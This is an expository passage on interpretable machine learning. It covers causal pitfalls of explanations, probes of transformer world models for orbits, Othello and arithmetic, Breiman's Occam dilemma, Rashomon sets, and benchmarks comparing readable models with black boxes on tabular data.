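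SHAP values only divide up a prediction, so reading them as effects on the outcome requires similar assumptions. Causal explanations of the prediction itself can also fail. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that existing methods assume no unmeasured factor affects both the features in the explanation and the model's prediction. This assumption is reasonable if the features are the pixels of an image, because the network uses nothing else. It fails for features that people find more useful, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, because other things in the picture may be related to both the collapse and the prediction.

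Zhao and Hastie stress that these curves should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. In an experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups have no systematic differences beforehand. Where an experiment is impossible, a rule for assigning treatment can sometimes provide some of this comparability. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (Athey and Imbens, 2017) uses data on 70,831 third-graders in Chicago, where schools required summer school for pupils who scored below a cut-off in reading or mathematics.

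Athey and Imbens compared average later mathematics scores among pupils fairly close to the cut-off and found that those below it scored 0.15 standard deviations lower than those above. This comparison makes summer school look harmful because the pupils below the cut-off were weaker to begin with. They then fitted a line to the scores on each side and compared the two lines at the cut-off, where pupils should be nearly alike. This time they estimated that summer school raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, though the result applies only to pupils near the cut-off. An ordinary predictive model could easily give summer school a negative weight and still predict scores well.

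Studying causes does not require a readable model. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers can study causes without relying on any single model, simple or complex, and recommends methods designed for causal inference. On this view, readability is valuable for other reasons, such as finding mistakes in the data.

Causal methods can use black-box models. Mullainathan and Spiess describe work that uses one model to predict the outcome from the background features and another to predict the treatment. In the simplest version, the analyst then checks whether people who got more treatment than predicted also had better outcomes than predicted. The analyst doesn't have to interpret either model, but the background features must include every important common cause of treatment and outcome.

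## Learned rules of thumb in place of a general law

In the pneumonia records, asthma looked protective because doctors' decisions had shaped the outcomes. Planetary orbits are a simpler case because one law of gravity produces them all. Yet a model that predicts orbits almost perfectly may contain many narrow rules instead of that law. Each rule works for some cases, and together the rules need not match any theory that a person has written down.

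### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions once a week or once every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next position.

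On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to achieve here because planets usually move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position already has a squared error more than 99.8% lower than predicting the average position on its orbit. The transformer's error was about 6,000 times lower than that of repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times lower at 100 steps ahead.

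Johannes Kepler also predicted planets' positions very accurately, by fitting ellipses. Newton's law explained the ellipses and gave further quantities, such as the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Their test looks at how a model generalises from a few examples. When many functions fit the same data, a learning method tends to pick some kinds over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. The analyst first specifies a state, meaning everything that determines what can happen next according to the theory. For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For a board game, it is the board. The probe then has four steps:

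1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two sequences leading to the same state get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new labels, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

Two measures summarise the comparison:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

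distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that always predicts 1 gives inputs in the same state the same prediction, as it should, but it doesn't distinguish between different states. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner gives two different states the same label half the time. The published scores therefore use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

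Orbits rarely share exactly the same state, so for them the probe uses labels that are linear functions of the state. It compares the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state, and checks whether the transformer's predictions for two orbits are close whenever the oracle's are. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

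### The recovered laws of force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces directly. When they supplied 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. They did this for five samples of systems, which they called galaxies. In the resulting formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

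| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the five formulas includes both masses, and three leave out distance. The outputs of those three can't vary by a factor of two, whereas Newton's force is 19,600 times stronger at the smallest simulated orbit size than at the largest.

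The experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law. When they gave the true states to a simple nearest-neighbour method, the same formula search found the correct law all five times. They also conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each galaxy, but the evidence doesn't quite support this. The galaxies are random samples from one test set, and the same fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The search could also return a different formula each time if the model followed one complicated rule that no short formula fits.

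That comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method, which received the masses. The transformer had to infer them from positions, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, correctly falls with distance but is still wrong. The force always points towards the star, so its direction doesn't depend on the masses.

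In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 saw 450 positions and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates of the values at the other positions were poor. Newer models can sometimes do better at this kind of task. In *Unsatz* (2026), AI agents investigate simulated worlds and submit a program describing each one. Claude Fable 5.1 solved two of its four worlds. It also solved two other worlds with the same mechanisms when it had the programs from the first investigations, but none without those programs. Across nine models, however, the agents solved only 6 of 35 first worlds.

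### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two simpler settings. In one, a counter moves along a line of up to five positions, and the model receives only the moves (left, right or stay). In the other, the model receives the moves of Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's tiles. After training, the models' top predictions were legal every time on the line and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

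The table gives the networks' probe scores, with their scores without pretraining in brackets. The line has five positions. Every network except the transformer carries forward a running summary of the sequence.

| Network | Line: respecting state | Line: distinguishing state | Othello: respecting state | Othello: distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
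| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

Scores on the line were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, pretraining didn't help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made it worse at telling different boards apart.

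Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group states by which moves are legal next. On the line, for example, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move. The Othello transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. When fine-tuned to predict the whole board, models often predicted a wrong board that had the right legal moves. Still, this grouping explains little of the low overall score, because most pairs of different boards also have different legal moves, and the transformer's score on those pairs alone is nearly the same as its score on all pairs.

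Pretraining did teach the transformer something useful about the board. It judged which colour had more tiles, a new task, with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same network without pretraining. The probe doesn't detect this gain, perhaps because it labels whole boards at random, while a tile count depends on individual squares. Among the five pretrained networks, those with better probe scores tended to do better on three such tasks, but five is a small sample.

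### Arithmetic from many small patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly how narrow rules can produce accurate answers. It examines how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, solve problems such as 226 − 68. The researchers ran the model on one problem, replaced one component's output with its output from another problem, and measured how far the answer shifted. This identified a circuit, the small set of components that most affect the answer. When they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

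In the circuit's later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Many responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron responds when the last digits imply a result ending in 8, and a third when the result is between 140 and 160. The first two both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178, but of these the third raises only the score of 158. Adding up these simple contributions, as an ensemble does, gives the right answer, although no single neuron has carried out the subtraction.

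Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. However, they chose the patterns by looking at the neurons, and a match required only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the pattern predicted. The 91% therefore doesn't mean that the patterns fully describe these neurons.

Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because each answer relies on several patterns. Problems the model got wrong matched more of the neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of patterns.

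A follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), found that models use many of the same neurons for equations, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt fixed over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The copied activity probably carries the answer, so this is stronger evidence that the formats share neurons than of how those neurons find the answer.

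Other researchers think the same kind of model uses something closer to an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the two camps and includes the "Clock" account from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) in the evidence for an algorithm. In that account, a model represents numbers partly as angles and adds them by adding the angles, as on a clock face. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for each digit position. These accounts may be partly compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' findings, since a neuron that detects results ending in 8 looks like a narrow rule on its own but could be part of a digit-by-digit calculation.

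### The board inside an Othello model

The strongest evidence that such networks can represent their subject in an organised way comes from Othello. Researchers use a probe, a small model trained to predict the state of each square from a network's internal activity. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that nonlinear probes could recover the board from a transformer trained only on lists of moves, while linear probes did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy in the later layers when tiles were labelled "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The labels matter because a tile that is "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next. Its colour therefore depends on both its label and whose turn it is, and a linear model can't combine those two facts in the either-or way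 required. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further support from seven families of language model.

Recovering the board doesn't show that the network has worked it out. The list of moves already determines the board, so a flexible enough probe could do the work itself, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about the nonlinear probes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

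share recovered = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 recovers 12.5% of what the network could have added if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95, but 80% if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.75.

Even a high share doesn't show that the network uses the information, since later layers may not use it. To test this, researchers have to change the internal board and see whether the predicted moves change. Both Othello studies did this, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the list of moves it was given was unchanged. This is good evidence that the network uses its internal board to choose legal moves, though the 2022 study claims such control only "in certain situations".

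A network can represent the board internally and still use narrow rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted small decision trees that predict each neuron's activity from the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, trees at most four questions deep accounted for over 70% of the variation in activity for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a particular line of tiles that makes a move legal. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network accurate, but deleting the neurons made it much worse.

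A commenter on the blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thinks many local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. This seems plausible because the network has a fixed number of layers and can't run one general rule over the squares in turn. The early layers build the board and the later ones turn it into legal moves, so a network fine-tuned on 100 examples may rely mainly on what the later layers have kept. This may help explain why probes find the board so clearly but Vafa and colleagues' test doesn't.

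### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame part of the orbit transformer's failure on its 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with a random internal code, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the published transformer, a linear probe recovered coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

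They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With only the last two, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. A standard approximation shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to gravity. A network given only two positions can't predict accurately without calculating something equivalent to the acceleration. The setting was also simpler than Vafa and colleagues'. The star never moved and always had the same mass, so the planet's current position alone determined its acceleration. The result doesn't show that the network could predict motion around a heavier star.

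With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. This version also made better long-range forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two versions by test error would therefore favour the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one.

A model that fails a test for Newton's law may still have structure. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, Kepler's ellipse is a compact model from which the observed positions follow. A model organised around ellipses could do badly on a probe that defines similar states by position and velocity. Suppose two planets are at the same distance from identical stars, moving at 97.6% and 99.7% of escape speed. Their positions and velocities are nearly the same, but the faster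 planet's ellipse is about eight times as long. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only a world model that the analyst specifies.

Passing a test can also be weak evidence. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated orbits whose internal frequencies are inversely proportional to orbit size raised to the power 1.4991, almost exactly the 1.5 in Kepler's third law. But every orbit in the data obeys that law, so any network that represents the frequencies accurately will reproduce it.

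In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) repeated the force test with transformers much like the original. They fine-tuned each one on 25 known forces per orbit and scored it by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.337. A second version, trained to predict movement relative to the star and changes in its own internal representation of each planet, averaged 0.544, about the cosine of a 57-degree error. That is closer to Newton's law but still far off. When they doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the second version scored 0.413 and the ordinary one 0.271. They trained each model only once. Of the nine versions they compared, the second version predicted the force's direction best, but another forecast positions with less than half its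 squared error.

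## Whether an equally accurate simple model exists

In the orbit experiments, the network that forecast positions best was not the one closest to Newton's law. Nobody has such a law for loans or illnesses, so the practical question there is whether an interpretable model could predict as well as the best black box. Leo Breiman, who introduced bagging and random forests, thought it usually could not.

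### The Occam dilemma and the DARPA chart

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, divided statisticians into two camps. One assumes a simple equation for how nature produces the outcome and estimates its weights. The other treats nature's process as unknown and looks for the function that predicts best. Breiman belonged to the second camp but thought it usually had to give up simplicity for accuracy, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." His evidence included the error rates of single decision trees and forests on ten data sets, five of which appear here.

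| Data set | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then extract information from the accurate model. In his example of 155 hepatitis patients, described by 19 features, 32 died, so predicting survival for everyone is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time and a forest 12.3%. The regression's weights identified features 7 and 11 as important, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest identified features 12 and 17 as important, and a forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the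 time. A readable model that predicts badly can therefore mislead people about which features matter.

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, made the dilemma a premise of a research programme. Its call for proposals described "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Its slides for bidders included a chart of model types by prediction accuracy and explainability. DARPA labelled the chart "notional" and based it on no particular data set, so it is not evidence for the trade-off. Turek's later DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, kept the label and dated the techniques to "circa 2016".

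### What a restriction must cost

One part of the trade-off claim is certain. Suppose a small class of models F₁, such as trees with at most seven end points, lies inside a larger class F₂, such as trees of any size. If L is the expected error on new cases, then

lowest L in F₂ ≤ lowest L in F₁

because the best small tree is also a member of the larger class. With unlimited data, an analyst who searches the larger class can't do worse.

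The two sides of the inequality can be equal, so it doesn't show that a restriction reduces accuracy on a given problem. Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and they think the vagueness of "interpretability" is an obstacle to one. The inequality also applies only when one class of models contains the other. Neither a GAM nor a seven-end-point tree is a special case of the other, so we can't rank their accuracy by logic alone.

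With limited data, restricting a model can even improve its predictions, because it lowers variance, as in Shmueli's example of the false model that predicts better. In Breiman's hepatitis data, a logistic regression on feature 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, against 17.4% with all 19 features, although the first model is the second with 18 weights set to zero. Estimating those weights from 155 patients evidently added more error than it removed. Breiman had singled out feature 12 using the same patients, so 15.7% is probably a little too low. Still, the one-feature model's error is only 3.4 points higher than the forest's, a difference of about five patients.

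### The Rashomon set

Breiman's essay also describes how many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, an idea that others later used against the Occam dilemma. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. With 30 features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and usually many of these models have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman found that removing 2% or 3% of the cases could produce a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also fitted a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions, all about equally accurate.

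Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), turned this into a measurable quantity. The Rashomon set of a class F contains every model whose training error L̂ is within a margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ lowest L̂ in F + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. In a class of a million trees, for example, the best might be wrong on 18% of cases. If θ is one percentage point and 400 trees are wrong on 19% of cases or fewer, the ratio is 0.04%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.

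One analysis starts by assuming that some simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's. An analyst can then fit only the simple class and expect a training error that exceeds the best complex model's true error by at most γ plus an allowance for chance. With 10,000 cases and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 1.5 percentage points. One way to show when the assumption would hold is to imagine that the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 0.0053% of complex models are good and the sample has 100,000 models, it will contain 5.3 good ones on average, with about a 0.5% chance of containing none.

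Real classes of simple models are not random samples, so another theorem uses two more realistic conditions. It requires that small changes in a model's predictions change its error only slightly, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. If both conditions hold, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of a certain size that fit inside it. A ball is the set of all models within a fixed distance of a central one.

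The theorem depends mainly on its second condition. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, then so does the best one, and that simple model is nearly as accurate however large the set is. The size of the set mainly determines how many such simple models there are. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend the condition by pointing out that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree can be far too large to read, like the one with 924 end points needed for eleven warning signs. Whether a *small* tree or GAM comes close to the ensemble depends on the data.

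### Thirty-eight data sets

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested their hypothesis on 38 data sets, using logistic regression, single trees, forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate the size of the Rashomon set, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data into training and test cases. They labelled each leaf using the outcomes in the training data, then counted the trees that came within five percentage points of the best result from any method.

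Even the published ratios described as "large" are around 10⁻³⁷ percent because of how they are counted. A tree with 128 end points can have 2¹²⁸ different sets of labels, and the sampling covers only the best set for each tree, so the estimate can't exceed 2.94 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. Dividing the published ratios by this maximum gives the share of sampled trees that were good enough.

| Data set | Sampled trees within five points of the best | The five methods |
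|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 100% | similar |
| Voting | 75% | similar |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 59% | similar |
| Mammographic masses | 47% | similar |
| Banknotes | 0.03% | all accurate |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | under 1 in 250,000 | all accurate |
| Monks-2 | under 1 in 250,000 | very different |
| Eye state | under 1 in 250,000 | very different |

None of the 38 data sets had both a large Rashomon set and large differences between the methods. This is weaker support than it seems, because the agreement partly follows from how the Rashomon set is measured. If nearly every sampled tree is within five points of the best, a properly fitted tree almost certainly will be too. In the credit card data, predicting the more common outcome for everyone probably comes close to the best accuracy.

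The banknote and digit data show that the methods can also agree when the set is small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr nevertheless suggest an easy check: run several methods, and search for a simple model if they perform alike. This is sensible, and if logistic regression is among the methods that do well, the analyst may already have a readable model.

### How noise favours simpler models

Nobody can predict exactly who will default or reoffend, because much of what determines the outcome happens after the prediction or goes unrecorded. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of noise explains why simple models often do well.

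The simplest kind of noise flips each yes-or-no outcome at random with probability ρ. A model with error e then has an error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Suppose a complex model is wrong on 10% of loans and a simple one on 15%. If a fifth of the outcomes are flipped at random, the errors become 26% and 29%. The complex model is still more accurate, but its lead shrinks from five points to three. If the Rashomon set includes every model within four points of the best, the simple model now belongs to it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that such noise can't shrink the set, measured by true error, although it may leave the set unchanged if no model lies close enough to the margin.

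Limited data can do the rest. Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. For the complex model above, the standard error on 500 cases rises from 1.3 to 2.0 points.
2. Training error therefore becomes a worse guide to test error, and overfitting gets easier.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back cases) and switches to a simpler class.
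4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will do.

They checked the third step by randomly flipping labels in four real data sets, and the trees selected by cross-validation became shallower as the noise increased. For the fourth, they counted good trees on 14 data sets and found that the Rashomon ratio fell as the permitted depth rose from one to seven. They also proved this under two conditions: every end point of a good tree has a clear majority of correct cases, and some of the features are too weak to produce a good model on their own. The ratio can rise even if the number of good trees falls, because limiting the depth removes a larger share of the bad trees than of the good ones.

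In a more direct test on 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes and listed all the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this, and that the link may not hold for every measure of error.

The third step has a gap, because simplifying a model is only one way to reduce variance. Another is to average many models, as forests do. Noise may lead an analyst to replace a deep tree with a shallow one, but this doesn't show that the shallow tree will be as accurate as a forest of deep ones.

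### Rudin's case against the dilemma

Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman saw a dilemma because he compared forests with the wrong simple models. One was linear regression, which can only model risk as rising or falling steadily with age. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a GAM can show. The other was the tree produced by CART, the greedy algorithm Breiman helped develop in 1984. Breiman's table shows that CART trees predict worse than forests, but CART may miss a better tree of the same size. Rudin doesn't blame Breiman, since computers in 1984 could not have searched for such a tree.

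Her main example is a data set of loan applicants that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought no readable model would be accurate enough. Forests, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine with curved boundaries classified 69.7% to 72.7% of cases correctly. A tree with seven end points, which an optimising algorithm found in 8.1 seconds, got about 72%, as did a GAM with 11 features and no pair terms. A two-layer model, which scores groups of related features and combines the scores, got 73.8%.

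On the FICO data, readable models were about as accurate as the black boxes, given that accuracy varied by about two points between test samples. Ordinary logistic regression, a linear model, got 73.1%, more than any of the black boxes. The results therefore support Rudin's claim that complexity is often unnecessary, but not her explanation that Breiman's linear models were too simple.

Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the same company, had told Breiman much the same in a comment on the 2001 essay. Hoadley's models did equally well with 27 to 36 features, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm. Benchmarks are needed to settle how common it is, because individual cases can't.

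In criminal justice, Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules based mainly on age and number of past crimes. Grote and Buchholz recount that Rudin found this list as accurate as COMPAS at predicting reoffending.

Rudin also gives a reason why a readable model may be *more* accurate. From 2007 her team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could follow the regression, their comments helped the team find problems in the data and refine the question, which improved the predictions. A comparison of test errors on a fixed data set does not measure this benefit. However, the final model need not be simple to benefit from the engineers' help, since the team could have fitted a black box to the corrected data.

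### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. Complex neural networks dominate tasks with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. Breiman's table roughly fits this distinction. The forest cut the error on letters by nearly three quarters but hardly changed it on diabetes. The glass data fit less well because they combine a high error with a large gap. However, they have only 214 cases in six classes, so the high error may come from too little data rather than noise.

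This makes the rule hard to apply, because an analyst can see the error of the best model so far but not the noise. An error of 28% could be due to chance, or to a more complicated pattern that nobody has found yet. The amount of noise also depends on the features. A default caused by a lost job looks random to a bank that doesn't record employment, but may be fairly predictable to one that does. Rudin and colleagues recommend considering the type of problem, which gives a reasonable first guess, but the analyst still has to test it.

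Rudin and colleagues agree that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function determines the outcome with no noise. They note that this is the case when a surrogate is fitted to a black box, because the black box always returns the same output for the same input. A simple model may therefore predict defaults as accurately as a random forest does, yet match the forest's own predictions poorly.

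Grote and Buchholz accept Rudin's argument for structured data with meaningful features, but note that machine learning often helps most with other kinds of data. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think choosing a model is easy there too, since researchers want the most accurate prediction and can check it by experiment. Researchers who choose this way give up readability without having found a readable model that is just as good.

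Another objection is that even if a simple model exists, no one may be able to find it. Finding the best sparse model is NP-hard for most types of readable model, including trees, rule lists and linear models with whole-number weights. Rudin and colleagues reply that current algorithms solve most problems of reasonable size in seconds or minutes, and that one of them, TreeFARMS, lists every good sparse tree. CART, however, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many attempts on different subsamples, so an analyst who tries only CART could wrongly conclude that no good small tree exists.

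The choice of margin is a more serious problem. With the five-point margin that Semenova, Rudin and Parr used, CART trees count as equal to forests on five of Breiman's ten data sets, including breast cancer, where the tree makes twice as many mistakes as the forest. On the FICO data, the differences are small compared with the variation between test samples, so treating the models as equal is reasonable for a study of that size. A lender with a million applicants might still care about a half-point difference in accuracy, which amounts to 5,000 decisions. The acceptable margin depends on the consequences of mistakes, and an analyst should choose it before seeing which models fall within it.

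### Equally good models that disagree

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to criticize statisticians who treated a well-fitting equation as a description of nature. The same objection applies to anyone who treats one accurate, readable model as the explanation. Rudin and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the FICO data using permutation importance, shown here as a percentage increase in loss.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of revolving credit in use |
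|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The two readable models, in the last two rows, differ as much as any pair. One relies heavily on the share of their credit that people are using, and the other does not use that variable at all.

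Good models can also disagree about individuals. Semenova, Chen and colleagues take all the distinct sets of predictions that models in the Rashomon set make, and measure how often two drawn at random disagree about a customer. If 80% of those sets are right about the customer, two will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. They also derive an upper limit on the average disagreement. With a one-point margin, this limit is about 8% when the best model is wrong on 2% of cases, and about 43% when it is wrong on 28%. So the choice between readable models can matter most to a customer on noisy problems, which are also where a readable model is most likely to match a black box.

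Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity. A user with the whole set can pick a model that fits what experts know, such as one in which predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, or one that treats groups more equally. The chosen model may be more sensible, but the data have not confirmed the knowledge behind the choice.

To find out which features matter, Rudin and colleagues recommend looking at all the good models together. The simplest version, which Aaron Fisher and colleagues proposed, reports the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any of these models. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model relies on the feature, and if the highest is near zero, none does. The Rashomon Importance Distribution, by Jon Donnelly and colleagues, also accounts for random variation in the data. It draws many new samples from the original cases, finds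 the good models for each sample, and pools each feature's importance. Rudin and colleagues report that the pooled importance is much more stable than importance from a single model, and better at recovering the features that produced the outcome.

This answers the objection that one model's ranking is arbitrary, but the ranges can still be misread. In the earlier example of two records of the same income, both ranges would start at zero because a good model can omit either record, and separate ranges can't show that every good model needs at least one of them. The ranges also depend on the class of models and on the margin. If the data are misleading, all the models in the set may be wrong in the same way, as accurate models of the pneumonia data would be if they all treated asthma as protective.

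## Measured accuracy gaps on tabular data

Readable models matched the accuracy of black boxes on the FICO loan data. To find out how common this is, researchers run the same methods on dozens of tabular datasets and record how often the readable models are less accurate, and by how much.

### Benchmarks built around readable models

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven widely used methods on twenty tabular datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on such data. Billa and colleagues call the study strong evidence against the trade-off and used it to choose two GAMs, the EBM and IGANN, for their own benchmark. IGANN builds its curves with a neural network.

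"No strict trade-off" means only that a readable model need not be less accurate. Black boxes could still be more accurate on most tables. Twenty tables are also too few to detect a moderate difference by counting wins. Suppose a black box is more accurate on 65% of all tables. Ruling out an even split at the usual 5% level would require at least 15 wins out of 20, which would happen only about a quarter of the time.

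Billa and colleagues ran a much larger benchmark, with 16 readable methods and 216 tables from PMLB, a public collection. They tested nine methods on 137 tables with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 with yes-or-no outcomes, using more than 700,000 training runs. Some methods, including the EBM, appear in both groups.

For numerical outcomes, they found a stable ranking, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. They could also predict which method would do better on a dataset from properties such as how linear its relationships are. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking, and the same properties gave no useful guidance. A bank that wants an interpretable model of loan default should therefore try several kinds on its own data.

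They also report an "interpretability tax" in training time, not accuracy. Methods that search for a very small model take much longer to fit. One example is GOSDT, which looks for a provably optimal sparse tree.

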